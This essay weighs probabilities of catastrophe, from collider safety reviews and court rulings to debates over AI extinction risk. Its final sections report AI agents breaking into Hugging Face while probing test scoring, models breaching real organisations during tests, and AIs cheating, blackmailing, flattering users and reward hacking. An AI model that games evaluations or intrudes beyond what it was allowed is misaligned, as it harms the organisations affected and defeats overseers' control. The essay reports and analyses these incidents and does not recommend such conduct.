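In CERN's official safety report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues also found no risk from black holes or strangelets. A more powerful machine needs a new calculation. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did one for a proposed successor, adding some astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had considered before.

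### When the safety argument may be flawed

A report that puts a risk at 1 in a billion is assuming that its own reasoning is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The first term of the formula is then just under 1 in a billion, and the second is 1 in a million. The overall risk is therefore about 1,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

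Making the published figure smaller barely changes the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If we put 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula instead of 1 in a billion, the answer is still 1 in a million.

Ord and colleagues estimated how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They acknowledge that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

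They also looked at simpler mistakes. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Most of these were rounding or copying errors, which often don't change a paper's conclusion, so 11% is a poor guide to how often an argument fails. But a long argument has many steps where an error could occur. One safety paper for RHIC had about 30. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

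Everyone working on a problem can also misunderstand it in the same way. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues asked what we would have to believe to accept the risk of running the LHC. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1 in 650. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low, and wanted further analysis before the machine ran.

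### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the collider dangerous. If astronomers found that they had misjudged the ages of the white dwarfs, we would lose a reason for confidence and go back to whatever probability we had before hearing it. The formula therefore needs a prior probability, and the result depends heavily on it. With a published risk of 1 in a billion:

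| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 million |

In the third row, allowing for mistakes changes nothing.

For black holes, the example's 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster given a flaw looks much too high. A disaster would require that the LHC can make black holes, that they are stable, that one stays inside the Earth, and that it grows quickly. Giddings and Mangano calculate that even stable black holes from the LHC would typically escape the Earth's gravity. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 1 in 100 chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance of disaster given a flaw is then 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the possibility of a flaw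 adds about 0.07 expected deaths, compared with 6,500 in the first row of the table. These figures are guesses too. Ord and colleagues are right that a low estimate needs an argument, but a high one does too.

Having several independent safety arguments also makes it less likely that all of them are flawed. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. A shared computer fault weakens the evidence from two missile sensors in the same way.

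Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering several lines of defence. The first two, that black holes evaporate and that stable ones would keep their charge, are not independent, but the link between them is reassuring. Black holes would lose their charge through quantum principles similar to those behind evaporation. If physicists are wrong about those principles, black holes might be stable, but they would probably stay charged. Cosmic rays would then already have left many of these black holes inside the Earth, and the Earth has come to no harm. The argument from dense stars covers the remaining, strange case in which black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate.

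A broader objection is that the formula could make almost anything look dangerous, since nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. The first reply is better, because the lack of a mechanism keeps P(X|not A) extremely low, whereas it is hard to be sure that tiny probabilities cancel exactly, as with Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues also point out that some tiny probabilities are reliable, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery.

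They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the 10% chance that it is right raises a published risk of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it still uses the figure of 1 in a million from their example, so it relies on the same guess about what happens if the safety argument fails.

### Mistakes in the earlier risk assessments

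Two groups of physicists assessed the strangelet risk before RHIC started, and Kent found that both had misunderstood their own results. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, calculated that ten years of operation had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. They said this meant it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, running it for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

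Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying in this way is the ordinary calculation of expected loss, though De Rújula called it "absurd".

The other group, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, wrote the review that Brookhaven had asked for. They noted that cosmic rays have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. On their most cautious assumptions, this showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

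Kent later guessed at how they had made their mistake. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have created about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore excellent evidence against a high risk but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

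After Kent complained, the group refined its calculation, lowered the limit to about 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the remark about a comfortable margin. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC based partly on the original version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

Ord and colleagues describe another gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would find themselves on an intact Earth even if most planets like it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap when RHIC had been running for five years. They allowed for it and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

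All these figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent says it is if current theory is correct. Busza's group later stressed that they found the theoretical arguments convincing enough without the evidence from the Moon's survival. Kent objected that people had treated the limits as reassuring on their own.

Kent also asked how small the risk would have to be. The target in British rules on nuclear waste was a yearly chance below 1 in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a disaster that kills everyone gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if we count future generations. But if a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can't show that the risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵ unless the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 1 in a trillion. Kent accepted that a policy nobody could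 apply consistently would need reconsidering. He also granted that the research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

### What the courts decided

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the LHC. They named black holes, strangelets and magnetic monopoles (another hypothetical particle) as possible causes of disaster. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the court considered whether the American contribution was a "major Federal action", which would require an environmental impact statement. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. The judge dismissed the case because American courts had no jurisdiction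 over the machine, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), but on different grounds. It held that Wagner had no right to sue, because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Even if it were, the American government didn't control CERN, so a ruling against the government wouldn't stop the collider. Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe.

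Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) considered a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich who wanted her government to make CERN limit the LHC's energy until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. The court agreed that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. It said current science must "practically exclude" an apocalyptic result.

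But the court rejected her complaint because she hadn't coherently explained how the disaster would happen. It said that if the state had to disprove every warning, it couldn't tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". Even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. The court treated any doubt beyond the limits of current knowledge as a residual risk that everyone has to bear. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, it required P(X|A) to be practically zero and accepted the remaining risk.

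Asking for a coherent account, like triaging bomb threats, is better than filtering. It also gives a reason to treat the LHC differently from a dropped pencil. But a coherent account can still be false. The court said that judges can't settle a scientific dispute themselves and left that assessment to the government, which relied on the prevailing view among physicists.

The woman feared that the planet might have less than five years left. The collider has now run for much longer than that, so her worst case was a false alarm. The Earth's survival is very weak evidence about whether the risk was zero or 1 in a million, since it would almost certainly have survived either way.

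### Judging the people who give the assurance

Johnson thought that courts could do more. A judge who can't follow the physics can still ask how likely the physicists are to be wrong, much as a reader who can't assess clever arguments can ask how often such arguments mislead people. He cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the shuttle. He proposes four lines of inquiry:

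- Is the underlying theory new, or still changing quickly?
- How many assumptions, calculations and observations does the argument rely on, and could some be wrong?
- Could groupthink or wishful thinking have led honest people to overlook a danger?
- Do the people giving the assurance have something to gain from it?

His preliminary answers were unfavourable to CERN. The evidence from white dwarfs rested on eight stars, and the data for five of them came from a single paper. Physicists' reasons for confidence had also changed. In 1999, they said that accelerators couldn't make black holes, in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 that dense stars showed there was no danger.

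Johnson describes the first two arguments as abandoned. That is fair for the first, but Giddings and Mangano still considered the case for evaporation very strong, and examined the evidence from stars in case it was wrong. Adding a backup argument shouldn't count against them.

Johnson's strongest point concerns the reviewers' independence. Five people wrote the official report, and all were listed at CERN's theory division, though one held a permanent post in Moscow. Mangano was one of the five, and Johnson says Giddings was about to take up a visiting position at CERN. He thinks it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety review like this.

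Physicists sometimes reply that they have children too and wouldn't risk the planet. Johnson agrees that none of them would do so knowingly, but thinks they might accept a small risk that other people wouldn't. A physicist who objected publicly would risk ridicule if the collider ran safely, and if the objection stopped the collider, nobody could show that the objection had been right.

How much a conflict of interest matters depends on what the reviewers would have said if the machine were dangerous. Suppose reviewers with a stake in the machine would call it safe 99% of the time if it is safe and 50% of the time if it isn't. Their approval then roughly halves the odds of danger. If independent reviewers would approve a safe machine just as often but a dangerous one only 1% of the time, their approval divides the odds by 99. A conflict of interest therefore makes an assurance less informative,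 but it doesn't raise the risk above what we thought before hearing the assurance.

Some of Johnson's evidence about people is weak. For example, Johnson took one joke at a CERN talk as a sign that dissent was unwelcome. John Ellis, who co-wrote the report, had asked who in the audience believed that microscopic black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser.

Critics make mistakes as well. Johnson wrote that Busza's group had found a 1 in 5,000 risk "comfortable", using a figure from Kent's paper. Kent had accidentally doubled the figure and corrected it to about 1 in 10,000 in 2015, after Johnson queried the numbers.

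Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slight and took no position on whether to stop the LHC. He wanted a judge to hear witnesses and examine internal documents first. Others suggested changing the review itself. Kent wanted people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on an acceptable risk well before it took place. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed a "blue team" to assess the danger objectively and a "red team" to argue that it is real, and Ord and colleagues recommend the same.

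Such experts are hard to find, since CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. But outsiders can check parts of the argument. Astronomers who don't work on colliders can check the ages of white dwarfs, and someone who knows a little probability could spot the mistake about running RHIC for 500 million years.

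## Warnings of human extinction from AI

Some researchers warn that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone. Physicists could use a well-tested theory to calculate what a collider would do, but nobody has a comparable theory for such AI systems, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an especially stark warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine its preferences, and that current methods will produce preferences very unlike ours. Once such an AI is more powerful than humanity, they expect it to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Other people think this is possible but far from certain, and they disagree with the sceptics mostly about what to do when nobody knows whether it will happen.

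### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of radical new technologies. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the books of Lenin and Hitler. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction from AI, as a distant possibility.

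Cowen also distrusts long arguments about the subject, because it is much easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it would adapt. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future will talk themselves into pessimism. This goes further than Alexander's idea of learned helplessness, because it gives a reason to expect the mistakes to lean toward pessimism.

His last point was that the world can't stay as it is, since American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. He added that AI could help with other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and that China may take the lead if Americans wait. So he wanted to "take the plunge", though he also supported work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In a podcast two months later, described in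 *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state.

Cowen's agnosticism is rather selective. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and rules out international cooperation. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, these predictions are doubtful too.

He is right that any specific story about extinction is unlikely, but extinction could happen in many ways, and their probabilities add up. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios and everyone dies in 100 of them, each scenario has a probability of 0.1%, but the chance of extinction is 10%.

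A stronger argument is that the world can't stay as it is. It concerns r, the share of the loss that a precaution averts, and doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. If slowing down American companies only meant that someone else built the same systems, r would be close to zero and the slowdown would be a poor precaution even against a large risk. But showing this would require evidence about what other countries would do, and being unable to tell whether the risk is real doesn't provide that evidence.

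### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to this reasoning. He considered three ways to make sense of it and rejected them all.

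On the first reading, things very rarely kill humanity, so we should keep to that low base rate unless we have a strong argument against it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We have no base rate for that, but he doesn't think this is a reason to relax. With AI, people can choose whichever reference class suits them. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander says that a more intelligent species has appeared and wiped out its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%.

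Laplace's rule of succession narrows the gap slightly, giving 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. Giving the inventions 90% of the weight and the species 10% yields about 10%, while weights of 99% and 1% yield about 2%. The weights matter more than the counting, and they can't be derived from either class. The species class is also historically doubtful, since some early human species lived alongside their successors for a long time, but it still serves Alexander's purpose of showing how easy it is to find a rival class.

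The second reading is that extinction has a 1% probability because it is one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes, but we could get any answer this way by splitting the outcomes differently. The aliens might want to study us, or their religion might require them to give us gingerbread cookies. Those outcomes shouldn't count as equally likely just because each is one item on a list.

On the third reading, we should assign zero probability to anything unproven. Alexander compares this to how people misread "no evidence" early in the coronavirus pandemic.

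None of these three readings is a good argument, and Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 5% or one in a million. But Alexander leaves out Cowen's support for alignment research and doesn't answer Cowen's argument that there is no stable alternative. Alexander shows that uncertainty doesn't make AI safe, but that isn't enough to show that slowing AI down would help.

### Is the answer 50% when we know nothing?

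Alexander also gives a rule for total uncertainty. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and we have no idea what either word means, we should say 50%. Anyone who gives another figure is relying on some information and should explain it.

This is reasonable for bloxors, because we have no more reason to believe the statement than its opposite. But the rule gives inconsistent answers when we can divide a question in more than one way. Suppose we know nothing about whether AI will kill everyone this century, so we put the chance at 50%. If we instead ask about each of the next ten decades, and put the chance of extinction at 50% in each decade that people reach, the chance of surviving the century is 1 in 1,024. Alexander makes a similar objection to counting scenarios.

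*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* similarly objects that uncertainty about a probability isn't evidence of its true value, which could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If we put 50% into a longer calculation because we don't know the probability, the error will carry through to the result.

Alexander's own prediction for AI is 33%, not 50%. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't show in his post how he reached that number, so by his own standard he needs to give readers a case as much as Cowen does. His later *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-time events, including AI extinction. That defence may well be right, but we would still need a reason to choose 33% over 3%.

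A person can also give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator who isn't sure of a 40% estimate might say "between 25% and 50%". For extinction, an honest range might be 0.1% to 33%. That range would justify any precaution with an action threshold below 0.1% and rule out any with a threshold above 33%, but most disputed policies probably have thresholds in between.

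### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case for setting the estimates aside in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, because a state that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify doing so to those who disagree. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

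**Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

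Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. For AI, some researchers have estimated when computers will match the human brain by guessing how many calculations the brain performs. These guesses are unreliable, and they don't cover whether people would lose control of AI.

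**Personal judgement.** This leaves guesses, which vary enormously. In late 2022, before the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) tried to persuade one another. They gave these chances of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
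|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differ by a factor of at least 100 between an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Other surveys haven't narrowed the range. Alexander cited one in which the typical AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%, and a later study compared a "concerned" group that put it at 25% with a group of sceptics that put it at 0.1%.

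Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This resembles the selection effect Trammell described. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That burden may be fair in politics, but looking for errors in only one direction is a poor way to estimate a probability.

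### A hundred million forecasts

If we can't check the forecasts, we might still be able to judge the forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this idea with a thought experiment about two forecasters. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts we would need from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G.

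The answer is about 100 million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

The number is so large because G is rarely wrong and never by much. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of events have a probability below 1%. On those events, the mistake costs G something on the order of 0.01 points, so his average over all events suffers by about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck, meanwhile, changes the score on a single event by about 0.3. Over N forecasts, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to about 0.3/√N:

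0.3/√N = 0.0001 when N is about 10 million

To see the gap clearly, we need luck to matter a good deal less than that, which takes roughly ten times as many forecasts.

But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would affect them equally, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and we could leave out the rest. Extreme exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 separate events that really have a one in a million chance, we should expect none of them to happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

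So a habit of exaggerating small risks can sometimes be detected. For human extinction from AI, though, it is hard to find 300 events similar enough to make the test informative, which is the reference class problem again.

### What they recommend, and two replies

Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't want governments to do nothing. They want governments to reject policies that seem compelling only if the risk of extinction is urgent and serious, above all restrictions on AI development. They favor policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond more quickly to new evidence.

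Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader asked how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. He didn't claim that this justified restricting AI.

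We can see what is at stake by putting rough figures into the threshold formula. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people and we value each life at $10 million, so the loss is $80 quadrillion. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long halt that works fairly well | $20 trillion | 50% | 0.05% |
| A long halt that hardly works | $20 trillion | 1% | 2.5% |
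| Outside inspections | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.00125% |

The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is above the first threshold and below the second, so that forecaster should favour a halt only if it would work. If a halt raised the risk by moving development to less careful companies, no estimate of the risk would justify it. The value of a halt therefore depends as much on how well it would work as on the chance of extinction, and people disagree about both.

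The inspections pass at nearly every estimate from the tournament. But Narayanan and Kapoor's test requires a policy to be helpful even when the risk is negligible, so the inspections would fail it unless they also brought $1 billion of other benefits. Applied strictly, the test gives no weight to preventing extinction. That makes it close to filtering, although Narayanan and Kapoor base it on an argument about what governments may legitimately do.

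A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended the use of probabilities, arguing that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, while numbers make disagreements easier to see and show how people would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. Another puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack then happens, by the rules of probability the first person's estimate of the extinction risk can rise to at most 1 in 10,000 and the second's to at most 12.5%. (The original example had the first person rising to 1 in 1,000, which is inconsistent with the other figures.) They would still disagree, but the attack would have surprised the first person much more, and other people could take that into account.

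She also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers contradicted one another about whether Russia would invade, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because they think forecasting works fairly well in geopolitics, where forecasters soon find out if they were wrong.

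*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that governments can't avoid relying on rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting, and either choice implied a judgement about the risk. Similarly, a government that leaves AI alone has made a judgement about its risk, even if it never writes down a number. The paper also denies that acting on warnings about AI means falling for a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss is used to justify action, since the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

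Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that neither side has solved. The chance that an asteroid will kill everyone is low partly because we would try to deflect it, so the low figure isn't a reason not to try. We can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody responded, but it isn't clear what "the risk if we do nothing" means for AI, because people create the danger and the safeguards together, and companies need controllable products anyway. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% may be assuming different amounts of effort to prevent it.

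### Separating evidence from ignorance

"P(doom)" is a common nickname for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes asking experts for more than one number. He thinks a single probability obscures the difference between randomness and ignorance.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. One side in six has a star, so the evidence *for* a star on the next roll is 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so the chance of a star is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two reflects our ignorance of the other three sides. Someone who wants a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

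For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), the certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn converts these to a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C/(C + N)

Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then give a probability of 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and puts the chance at one in four, which leaves nothing for research to add. The second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.1%, Plausibility is 99.7%, and research could move the estimate almost anywhere. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from both would miss this difference.

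The method may also show where people disagree. The concerned group at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, such as 0.05%, if the sceptics had much more evidence against it and the concerned group admitted much more ignorance. Lohn doesn't think this explains their disagreement, because the two groups gave different reasons. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species driving out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

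Ignorance matters a great deal when we combine experts. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they reached their views independently. The result depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%:

| The remainder is | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| certainty of no catastrophe (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| certainty of no catastrophe (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

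Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts the contradiction as ignorance. Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is a serious shortcoming. He also warns that experts have had less practice at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, and that policymakers should be sceptical of all three.

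The conversion to a single probability is less reliable than it looks when there is a lot of ignorance. If a little more evidence for catastrophe moved the second expert from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.002, 0.003, 0.995], the probability would rise from 25% to 40%. If we split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead of leaving it out, the original triplet would give almost exactly 50%. For someone who knows nothing at all, as with bloxors, the triplet is [0, 0, 1] and Lohn's formula divides zero by zero, while Alexander's rule gives 50%.

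The three numbers aren't enough to decide what to do, either. For a precaution with a threshold of 1%, the second expert's Belief is too low to justify acting but the Plausibility is far above the threshold, so whoever decides still has to choose how to treat the ignorance. Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, are useful mainly because they show how much of an estimate is guesswork. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests reducing the guesswork by tracing each step from a hazard to the harm and estimating the steps separately, much as Kent did for strangelets.

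### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make predictions about the AIs we have now. Millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. The three have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers train AIs to seem friendly. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of AIs cheating, blackmailing and flattering users as signs of alien motives.

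Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are compatible with a plot to poison everyone, but such a plot is implausible without specific evidence. They think the bad behaviour looks more human than alien, and that developers can fix problems as they appear, because AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable.

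They are right that evidence can't count only in a theory's favour. Suppose we would see AIs misbehave 90% of the time if the theory were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and supports the theory, but good behaviour has a ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1/7, and counts against it. If Yudkowsky and Soares say that good behaviour tells us almost nothing because the theory predicts it too, then misbehaviour can't give the theory much support either, unless it is of a kind that other theories make very unlikely.

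One reply is that some dangers won't appear until AIs are much more capable, so a logical argument may be all we can have in advance. We can learn little about an AI that can deceive its trainers by studying one that can't yet. This is a fair explanation for the lack of evidence, but it isn't evidence that the dangers are real.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, gives a better answer. He says that a lack of proof is a fact about our arguments, not about the world, so someone who is still unconvinced after hearing a bad argument should say that their prior is low. He accepts that missing evidence counts against a theory that predicted we would have it by now. For example, someone who had predicted that every AI as large as today's would be obviously sociopathic would be wrong.

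A critic answered that a book by leading experts should contain the best arguments available, so its failure to convince is evidence against its conclusion. This is true to the extent that a correct warning would have better arguments than a mistaken one. If a real danger would be hard to demonstrate in advance, experts would be almost as likely to write a weak book about it as about a false alarm.

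Some reassurances can also be criticized as unfalsifiable. One is that people will notice and fix every serious problem in time, which we can test only on past problems.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late to prevent the harm.

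There was more evidence of AI misbehaviour in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. In late July, Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

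These incidents show that capable AI agents sometimes cause serious harm that nobody asked for, and that many of them can do it together. They don't show that an AI would try to kill everyone, or that it could do so against determined resistance. They also fit both rival theories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to harm people as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Barnett and colleagues already counted "reward hacking", in which an AI scores well without doing the task properly, among the plausible risks.

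Suppose these incidents are twice as likely if AI is on course to cause extinction as they are if it isn't. After such an incident, a person who had put the probability of extinction at 0.38% should raise it to about 0.76%, and one who had put it at 3% should raise it to about 5.8%. Their estimates would still differ by nearly as large a factor as before.

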